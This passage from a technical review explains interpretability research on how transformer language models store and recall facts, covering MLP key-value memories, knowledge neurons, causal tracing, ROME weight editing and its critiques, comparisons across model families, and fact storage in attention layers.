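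In 2020 the researchers had suspected that MLPs work partly by suppressing the leading candidate token. The 2022 results suggested instead that MLPs mainly promote tokens. In GPT-2, the ten strongest neurons of a layer gave an average score of 1.3 to tokens that rose to first place and stayed there, but only 0.1 to tokens that dropped out of first place. The tokens that dropped did so mostly because other tokens rose. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading candidate's score.

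Geva and colleagues also changed GPT-2's behavior by fixing the outputs of ten neurons at a high level. The values of these neurons favored words like "safe" and "thank". On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. The experiment shows that the values affect what the model writes roughly as their top tokens suggest, which one can't establish just by reading lists of those tokens.

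### Whether single neurons store single facts

The key-value formula raises the possibility that a particular neuron stores "Warsaw". The best-known attempt to find such neurons, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), estimated how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer and found about four important neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. Suppressing neurons picked by a simpler method lowered it by 1.5%.

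So these neurons influence the answer, but they are probably not the only place where the model stores the fact. Suppressing them removed only 29% of the answer's probability, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 36%. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of their neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to questions about capitals in general and have little to do with Poland.

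In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out every step of how a model looks up a fact. They studied how Pythia-2.8b names an athlete's sport, and reduced the relevant part of the model to five consecutive MLPs. The input to these MLPs was the sum of two vectors, one for the athlete's first name and one for the surname, which attention had brought together. From this sum, the MLPs identified the right sport out of three for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

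The task is hard because neither name is enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a model shouldn't conclude that anyone called Michael Duncan did. A neuron that reads only the sum of the two names can't make this distinction. If its key is $u$, then

$$u \cdot (\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan}) + u \cdot (\text{Tim} + \text{Duncan}) = u \cdot (\text{Michael} + \text{Duncan}) + u \cdot (\text{Tim} + \text{Jordan})$$

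If both real players score above the neuron's threshold, at least one of the mixed-up names must score above it too. This is another case of interference, because names that share a part have overlapping keys.

The model could get around this by giving each neuron only a few athletes whose names don't mix. Each of Jordan's neurons would then detect "Michael" and "Jordan" together in one step and add everything the model had learned about him. The researchers tested this idea in several ways, and it failed. When they blocked the paths by which one MLP influences the next, performance dropped, so the lookup takes more than one step. They also switched off one neuron at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. Knowing which neurons mattered for one fact barely helped predict which mattered for another, except for two facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic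 Games. In neurons with a direct effect on the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to the combination of names arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had already computed the rest.

The alternative hypothesis was that early MLPs scramble the sum, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" no longer resemble each other, and that later MLPs look up the result. The evidence was mixed. The MLPs did largely break up the sum, but information about the sport increased fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with no clear division between scrambling and lookup.

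The researchers found one neuron with a recognizable role. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responds more strongly to the baseball player 89.3% of the time. When they replaced its output with its average, the typical probability of the right answer for baseball players fell from about 85% to 75%. The neuron responds to a whole category of athletes, and the model still mostly gives the right answer without it. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". The researchers concluded that they had "mostly failed" at their more ambitious goal of explaining the complete mechanism.

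### Building an MLP that stores given facts

Using a separate neuron for each fact would also be very inefficient. In a model with $d = 1024$, a neuron with one key and one value has 2,048 weights, but specifying one of 1,024 possible answers takes only 10 bits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) shows how an MLP can store facts much more efficiently by spreading each one over all its neurons. "Hebbian memory" is another name for the linear associative memory described above.

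They compute the weights directly from a list of keys and values, without training:

1. Fill two matrices $A$ and $G$ with random numbers.
2. Turn each key into a new vector $\phi(k_i) = (A k_i) \odot (G k_i)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number.
3. Store the values under these new keys in a linear associative memory, $B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top$.

The finished MLP computes $B\,\phi(x)$. It has the same three matrices as Llama's MLPs but a simpler gate. The second step makes the overlap between $\phi(k)$ and $\phi(x)$ roughly proportional to $(k \cdot x)^2$. Squaring leaves a perfect match at 1 but shrinks partial matches. In the capitals example, an overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36, so the Polish key returns about $(1, 0.36)$, and the lead of "Warsaw" grows from 0.4 to 0.64.

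Garcia and colleagues call this lead the margin. For keys and values that point in random directions, they prove that the smallest margin among $F$ stored facts is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to $md$, and so to the number of weights, and an MLP can store many more facts than it has neurons. Each fact changes every column of $B$. Removing one neuron from a large MLP of this kind would slightly disturb all the facts and probably erase none.

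The keys and values in real models are clustered rather than random, so another bound includes penalties for crowding. The best version of the method, which adapts the matrices to the keys and values, needed between 10 and 104 times fewer weights than an earlier construction to store the same number of facts.

To test whether a transformer can use such a store, they took an MLP trained in the ordinary way on a set of facts and inserted it into a small transformer. The input was a key surrounded by junk tokens, and attention had to move the key to the last position. On its own, the MLP answered exact keys correctly once every margin was above zero. Inside the transformer, accuracy stayed low until the margins were larger, because the query delivered by attention also contained traces of the junk. The query $(0.96, 0.28)$ in the earlier example caused the same problem on a small scale.

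The construction shows that an MLP can store a fact without storing it in any particular neuron, which would help explain why the DeepMind team had so little success with single neurons. It doesn't show that training produces the same arrangement. The paper also proves that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory after a correction for correlations between neurons, but this equivalence, like the key-value formula, is a mathematical identity that holds whatever the MLP computes.

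### MLPs that never see the context

Attention adds information from other tokens to an ordinary MLP's input, so the MLP's output depends on the context as well as on its weights. *MemoryLLM* offers a way to estimate how much this dependence on context matters.

Jaiswal and colleagues trained transformers from scratch in which attention works as usual, but every MLP receives only the vector of the current token, before attention has added anything to it. Each MLP therefore produces the same output for the token "Jordan" whether the text is about Michael Jordan or the river Jordan. Since the output depends only on the token, the researchers could compute it in advance for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and replace the MLPs with a table of these outputs.

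They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on a collection of web pages called C4. All four models learned from 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Total weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 265 million | 23.19 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 22.08 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 20.93 |
| Ordinary | 737 million | 19.73 |

MLPs are of some use without context, since MemoryLLM with 737 million weights did better than the small ordinary model. But access to context makes MLP weights much more useful, since even with 1.2 billion weights, MemoryLLM did worse than an ordinary model with 737 million.

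Not all the MLP weights need that access. A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM moves some of them to a component that reads the residual stream, including what attention has added. With three-eighths of the MLP weights in that component and the rest still limited to the current token, a model of about 1.2 billion weights came close to the performance of an ordinary model of the same size after 150 billion tokens of training.

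Jaiswal and colleagues also tested what the context-free MLPs contribute by reducing their output in a trained model. Halving the output lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, by 39%, and lowered the scores on four tests that they class as reasoning by between 1% and 11%. They conclude that recall depends more on the MLPs than reasoning does. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because some of the reasoning scores had little room to fall. The model scored only 52% on Winogrande with the MLPs at full strength, and guessing gives 50%. One of their recall tests, LAMBADA, also depends heavily on the context, because it asks for the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading the whole passage.

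The five-eighths figure from Flex-MemoryLLM doesn't measure how much of an ordinary MLP's work is independent of context, because attention and the MLPs were trained together under the new restriction, and attention may have taken over work that MLPs usually do. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined in 2020, a key for text ending in "substitutes" could work almost as well from the current token alone, but a key for television shows could not, because a word like "episode's" may be several tokens back.

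## How attention and MLPs together recall a fact

Recalling a fact usually takes both kinds of layer, because the words that identify the fact are at different positions. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model has to combine the tower's name with the word "city" and produce the answer after "of". MLPs can't move information between positions, and the prompt doesn't contain the answer for attention to copy.

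### From the Space Needle to Seattle in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts of this kind through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights in 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights in 28 layers). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. In their terms, the Space Needle is the subject, being in a city is the relation, and Seattle is the attribute. They describe three steps:

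1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. GPT-J splits the name into "Space", "Need" and "le", so this happens at "le". Since "le" comes before "city", the MLPs can't know which attribute the prompt will ask for, and they add many.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position, "of".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at "of" attend to "le", and their output favors "Seattle".

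To test whether information moves this way, the researchers stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier ones. They set the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity, so the softmax gave them a weight of zero. They blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information might otherwise get through in a neighboring layer. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, for example from 50% to 20%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

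For the enrichment step, they converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into scores for every token in the vocabulary. They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's original token vectors, so the layers must have added most of this information. Setting the MLP outputs at this position to zero in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

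This measure counts words related to the subject, which aren't always true attributes of it. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The 88% therefore shows that early MLPs supply much of what the model associates with a subject, but it doesn't show that they supply any particular fact.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues checked which token each attention layer's addition to the last position favored most. In GPT-2 XL, that token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The figure for attention fell to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject. It also fell, by up to half, when the researchers gave attention an early version of the subject's residual stream, from before the MLPs had enriched it.

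Attention heads select the answer from many candidates as well as moving it. When a layer extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens favored by the subject's residual stream, but first in the attention output. Some heads may also have learned the association themselves. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head, applied to one of the subject's tokens, ranked the answer among the top ten tokens. These mappings involved 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. The calculation is approximate because it applies the weights to the original token vectors, not the enriched ones that the heads read. Still, it suggests that attention weights store part of the long-term memory of a fact.

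### Partial answers that add up

No single head has to find "Seattle" alone. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, calculated how much each component of Pythia-2.8b adds to the score of each possible answer. They could do this because the residual stream is a sum and the step from it to the scores is nearly linear. A head's output is also a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could separate what the head gets from the subject from what it gets from the relation. They found four kinds of contribution:

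- Subject heads attend to the subject and favor its attributes, whatever the prompt asks. One such head adds to the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and favor many answers of the right type, such as countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both, and favor the correct answer more than other answers of its type.
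- MLPs at the last position also favor many answers of the right type, but don't favor the correct one over the rest.

With some invented scores, the Space Needle prompt might work like this:

| Candidate | From subject heads | From relation heads and MLPs | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2 | 2 | 4 | 71.1% |
| Washington | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9.6% |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9.6% |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9.6% |

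The subject heads alone would give "Seattle" and "Washington" 44% each, and the relation heads and MLPs alone would give each of the three cities 32%. One answer is clearly ahead only when these contributions are added together. Its lead of 2 points makes its probability after the softmax more than seven times that of the runner-up. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 if it is even, adding 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. The result is above zero only for multiples of 6, though neither test is enough on its own to identify them.

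Counting top tokens, as Geva and colleagues did, misses contributions like these. A subject head that favors "Washington" slightly more than "Seattle" helps produce the right answer but would not count as an extraction. The 68.2% for attention and 31.3% for MLPs therefore don't measure how much each raises the answer's score.

The evidence that models recall facts by adding up separate contributions comes mainly from one model and a small set of handwritten prompts. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in brief checks of other models, but their early results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. They also studied MLPs only at the last position. They found that those MLPs don't single out the correct answer, but MLPs at earlier positions could still add information about the subject.

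### Causal tracing

The idea that MLPs enrich the subject goes back to an experiment by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject, so the model can no longer tell that the prompt is about the Space Needle. Its probability for "Seattle" falls.
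3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring an MLP output in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.4. Experimenters usually restore the outputs of several adjacent layers together.

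Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where Geva and colleagues later found the extraction step.

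The researchers also tested whether restoring the residual stream helps only because later MLPs process it. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. By the upper layers, the residual stream apparently already contains what the middle MLPs contribute.

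Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLPs take in a description of the subject and output the properties memorized about it, which attention later copies to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

### Writing a new fact into one MLP

To test their proposal, they tried to give GPT-2 XL and GPT-J false facts, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris, by changing a single matrix. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's second matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory. The key is the list of neuron outputs that $W$ multiplies, and an edit has three steps:

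1. To get the key $k_*$, run texts that end with "Space Needle" through the model, each with a different random opening, and average the neuron outputs at the subject's last token.
2. To get the value $v_*$, search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also tries to keep the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" unchanged.
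3. Change the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$ summarizes the keys that the MLP normally receives, and is estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and of all the changes that achieve this, ROME makes the one that least alters the outputs for the other keys.

The two-fact memory from the previous section shows how $C$ protects other facts. Its matrix returned $(1, 0.6)$ for the Polish key $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ for the Hungarian key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the edit should make the Polish key return $(0, 1)$, which stands for "Budapest". With these two keys, $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$, and the change is

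$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.75\\ 0.4 & -0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The MLP now returns $(0, 1)$ for the Polish key and still returns $(0.6, 1)$ for the Hungarian key, because the Hungarian key is at right angles to $(1, -0.75)$. A real MLP receives far too many different keys for an edit to leave every other output unchanged, so an edit can only keep the unwanted changes small.

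A "rank-one" change is one column times one row, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. This leaves a detectable pattern in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they had written for the purpose. For 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, they measured how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, for the edited prompt and for paraphrases. They also checked how often the old answer stayed ahead for similar subjects to which it still applied:

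| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

The edits also affected the model's free-form writing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine but still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy. ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest MLP effects. The researchers took this to confirm that those MLPs store the facts.

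### The argument that the middle MLPs store the fact

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. After noise has hidden the subject, restoring the middle MLP outputs at its last token brings back some of the probability of the right answer.
2. Those outputs therefore contain the fact.
3. The weights of the same MLPs put it there.
4. Changing those weights changes the answer, also for paraphrases, and works best where tracing finds the largest effects.
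5. An edit works best where the model already stores the fact.

If all five are true, the middle MLPs store the fact. The restoration result is reliable for the models tested, although restoration recovers only about a third of what the noise removed (6.6 of 18.6 points).

The restored outputs may not contain the fact. The noise hides which tower the prompt is about, so restoring anything that identifies the Space Needle should help the model answer correctly, even if a later component supplies "Seattle". The test with held MLP outputs makes it unlikely that later MLPs at the same token supply it, but the attention heads that map subjects to answers could. An MLP's output also depends on its input, which may already contain part of the association from earlier layers. Geva and colleagues found that the enrichment is spread over many early MLPs, including some below the middle layers that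 ROME edits.

A successful edit is also limited evidence that the edited matrix stored the original fact, because any matrix can serve as a linear associative memory, whatever it did before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. A successful edit shows that the rest of the model can use the new fact from that matrix, but the model may have retrieved the old fact from somewhere else. Using edits to locate facts therefore assumes that edits work best where the model stores the fact. Comparing tracing and editing results for each fact can test this assumption.

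### Tracing hardly predicts where edits work

Hase and colleagues made this comparison for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing effects are largest in the early to middle layers on average, but many individual facts had their largest effect elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the assumption were right, ROME should do better on a fact when it edits a layer where that fact has a large tracing effect.

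The researchers edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

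One reason for caution is that ROME almost always succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. It scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the result also held for paraphrases, similar subjects, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset. Hase and colleagues then tried to make the editing task more like tracing, for instance by erasing or strengthening a known fact. In the closest match, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject. Tracing did help predict success in that task, but it explained only about an additional 3% of the variation.

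In defense of the original account, Meng and colleagues had expected that any middle MLP could store any fact. On that view, an edit should work in several layers, including ones that don't hold the fact. This answers part of the objection, but it also means that a successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored. Nor does it explain why edits worked so far outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong edit in one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten others.

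They also defend causal tracing as a way to find which activations carry information about the fact as the model runs. It identified the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. But one can't infer from those activations which weights to edit, or from a successful edit where the fact is stored.

### What an edit changes

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested whether ROME changed facts at all. They edited GPT-2 XL to output that a lawyer treats a toothache, but the model still gave "dentist" for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term. After they edited the capital of Canada to be Rome, the model completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". On larger sets of facts, nearly every edit to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7b worked on the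 original prompt, but edits succeeded much less often on synonyms and reversed statements.

Earlier tests had also found that editing a fact often fails to change the model's answers about what follows from it. Niu and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods succeeded on about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of questions that required a further step. For example, after an edit changes a person's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that the person studied in Boston instead of Dublin.

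Niu and colleagues also found that the same methods work on grammar. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL write "The authors near the taxi drivers is", and the error carried over to "The authors near the dancers" but not to sentences about pilots. When they traced grammatical agreement, they didn't find the separation between an early effect of MLPs and a late effect of attention, and many individual facts didn't show it either. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of which tokens go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

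The reversed statements are a harsher test than they seem. Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in one direction, and that changing the reverse statement takes a second edit. Facts learned in ordinary training often have the same limitation. Chughtai and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and argue that their mechanism makes this likely, because heads that extract B from A do nothing to extract A from B. An edited fact that fails in reverse may therefore resemble a trained one in this respect. (It's also unclear what the edited model should write after "Rome is the capital of", since "Italy" is still true.)

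The failures with synonyms are harder to explain away. ROME takes its key from the exact words "Space Needle" or "toothache", so another name for the same thing may produce a different key and retrieve the old answer. The model that wrote "dentist" for "tooth pain" still had the old association somewhere. That fits a suggestion by Thibodeau, cited by Chughtai and colleagues, that ROME adds a "loud" fact, which would drown out the old one without replacing it.

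These results count against the claim that one small change to one MLP reaches everything the model has learned about a subject. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that MLPs store facts. An MLP could store both "toothache, dentist" and "tooth pain, dentist" under different keys, in which case changing one would leave the other alone. Likewise, finding grammar in the same layers as facts shows only that MLPs aren't reserved for facts.

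### Holding, moving and reading out

Much of the disagreement comes from using "store" for three different jobs. A component holds a fact if its weights supply information that its input doesn't contain. It moves a fact if it carries that information from one position to another, and reads a fact out if it uses what is in the residual stream to raise the answer's score. An attention head could do all three if it attends to "le", the last token of "Space Needle", and its weights turn "Space Needle" into "Seattle".

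| Test | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention between two positions | Whether information moves between them | Where that information came from |
| Setting a component's output to zero | Whether the model needs that output | Whether the component held the fact or only prepared the input for another |
| Causal tracing | Which activations carry enough information to bring the answer back | Which weights supplied it |
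| Holding a component at its corrupted output | Whether a restored activation works through that component | Whether the component adds the fact or processes what it receives |
| Calculating contributions to the answer's score | Which components read the answer out | Where the fact was before that |
| Editing weights | Whether the model can use a new fact written there | Where the old fact was |

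None of these tests directly measures whether a component stores a fact. The experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues restored a very small model's old MLP weights comes closest. The tests on real language models support the view that early MLPs at the subject supply much of the information needed for recall, and that attention moves this information to the last position and does much of the reading out. Some attention heads seem to store associations too, so the evidence doesn't establish how much of any particular fact each component stores.

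### Other families of models

Nearly all these results come from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, they used 100 facts that it had completed correctly, and focused on the subject's last token.

In causal tracing, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect in most of the GPT and LLaMA models. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in the 1.5-billion-weight model this effect was larger than the effect of restoring MLP outputs. The DeepSeek models built on Qwen showed the same pattern, but those built on LLaMA did not.

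The next test seemed to contradict this. The researchers restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding one component at its corrupted output, in the layer where that component's tracing effect was most concentrated. If attention were essential in Qwen, this should have removed much of the benefit of restoring. The reductions, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Model | Holding the MLP | Holding attention |
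|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the two where tracing had suggested it was important. Choe and colleagues then zeroed each component's outputs in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 top-scoring tokens were still related to the subject. This time, blocking early attention caused a large drop in that count in the Qwen-based models. The researchers trust this knockout more because attention can pass information along other paths if only one layer is corrupted.

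Their explanation is plausible, but a knockout can't show that attention holds the facts. If early attention adds nothing at "le", the MLPs there never receive "Space" and "Need", so they can't identify the tower. The same drop would occur if attention only assembled the name and the MLPs held everything about it. To check whether long names were responsible, Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects. The large effect of early attention in the Qwen-based models remained, so assembling names can't be the whole explanation. But they report only the tracing results for these subjects, and tracing doesn't identify which weights supply the information.

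The families are also less uniform than the main results suggest. The four models in the table, which are those in the paper's main text, have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Among the other models, early attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, and the knockout results pointed to attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Both attention and MLPs mattered in a Qwen-based DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, the largest size tested, and the results for the 7-billion-weight version were inconsistent. Each model was tested on 100 facts, so some of these differences could also reflect which facts each model happened to know.

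Choe and colleagues looked for a design feature that would explain why Qwen differs. MLP size, the number of attention heads and vocabulary size didn't separate the models that relied on early attention from those that relied on early MLPs. Sharing keys and values between heads didn't either, since both the LLaMA and the Qwen models do it. The DeepSeek models started as Qwen or LLaMA models and kept broadly the same tracing pattern after further training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the difference probably arose when the original models were trained.

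## Why training puts associations mostly in MLPs, and when in attention

In most of the models discussed so far, though perhaps not in those built on Qwen, early MLPs supply much of what the model has learned about a subject. The architecture doesn't require this, because training can also store facts in the weights of attention layers, and in some experiments it does. The usual division must therefore come from how training proceeds, how many weights designers give each kind of layer, or both.

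### Two places for the same facts

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that a transformer with a single attention layer can store a list of facts either in its attention weights or in its MLP.

A linear associative memory with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can store only $d$ facts if its keys are at right angles. It can store almost $d^2$ if its keys and values point in random directions and every key has a different value. The stored facts then interfere with one another, but recall is still correct as long as the right value gets the highest score. An MLP with $m$ neurons can store almost $md$ facts. In both cases, the number of facts grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

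The factor hidden by the word "almost" can be large. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), the proof for a single matrix requires the number of weights, $d^2$, to be much larger than $n(\log n)^4$, where $n$ is the number of facts. For 10,000 facts, that means far more than 72 million weights. In practice, fewer weights seem to be enough. When Nichani and colleagues trained such memories, the number of weights needed grew only in proportion to $n \log n$.

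They then set a recall task. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation, such as "Poland" and "capital", at random places among meaningless tokens, and the model has to produce the answer, "Warsaw", at the end. Attention must first find the two relevant tokens, and the model can then get from them to the answer in two ways.

One way uses only attention. The value and output matrices turn "Poland" into the sum of all the answers that apply to Poland, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. The right answer is the only one that appears in both sums:

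| Candidate | From "Poland" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| złoty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Budapest | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This closely resembles what Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b, where subject heads and relation heads each contribute part of the answer.

The other way is to store the association in the MLP. Attention copies the vectors for "Poland" and "capital" to the last position without changing them, and the MLP maps their sum to "Warsaw".

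Suppose there are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, and therefore $SR$ facts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the MLP version needs $md$ to be at least $SR$. The attention version needs $d$ to be at least $R$ and at least the number of possible answers per relation. Both versions need the heads' combined width (the number of heads times the length of their vectors) to be at least $S + R$, so that attention can separate the relevant tokens from the meaningless ones. Llama-3-70B has 64 heads of 128 numbers per layer, a combined width of 8,192, so under this design one layer could handle only about 8,000 subjects and relations in total. A real model must use its layers differently, if only because most names span several tokens.

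Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer models of many shapes. With 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight possible answers per relation, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge attention, or the reverse, and accuracy stayed close to 100% as long as attention stayed above a certain minimum size. Across shapes, the largest number of facts a model could memorize grew in proportion to its total number of weights, so on this task an MLP weight could store about as much as an attention weight.

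However, the task suits attention because no two relations share an answer. If "born in" and "died in" both had cities as answers, the table would give a person's birthplace and place of death two points each, so they would tie. Nichani and colleagues do not establish how much large models use either design.

### How attention can hold facts without an MLP

Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, studied single attention layers with no MLP at all, and allowed relations to share answers. His example has three people. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born in Singapore and lives there, and Colin was born in Malaysia and lives there. One head can store all six facts with these contributions to the scores:

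| Word | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The head attends equally to the person and the relation, so its output is the average of their two rows. "Astrid born in" gives 0 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore, and "Astrid lives in" gives 1 for Malaysia and 0 for Singapore. Each relation has a default answer, and Astrid's answers match the defaults. Bernard and Colin have strong entries that outweigh the default, so "Bernard lives in" gives 1 for Malaysia and 2 for Singapore.

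This works because the facts form a convenient pattern. Suppose instead that Bernard was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore, the reverse of Astrid. Let $a$, $b$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ be the amounts by which "Astrid", "Bernard", "born in" and "lives in" favor Singapore over Malaysia. The right answers would require

$$a + \beta > 0, \qquad b + \lambda > 0, \qquad a + \lambda < 0, \qquad b + \beta < 0$$

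The first two conditions make $a + b + \beta + \lambda$ positive and the last two make it negative, so no choice of numbers satisfies them all. A single neuron has the same problem with Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan. An attention layer can avoid this problem by attending more to one word or the other depending on the combination. An MLP can avoid it more directly, because its nonlinearity lets it respond to a combination without responding to each part.

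Wong trained small attention layers on random databases of up to 200 facts, in 3,947 pairings of layer and database. Enlarging the value and output matrices improved recall more than enlarging the query and key matrices. That makes sense if the value and output matrices hold the answers while the query and key matrices determine how much weight each word gets.

Layers also stored less when the right answer needed a higher probability. Wong measures the size of a database by its rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in it. When the required probability was at least 75%, layers could memorize databases with three to four times the layers' own estimated rank. At 95% the factor was one to two, and at 99% it was below one. These experiments confirm that attention can memorize facts on its own, but they used vectors of at most six numbers and didn't compare attention with MLPs.

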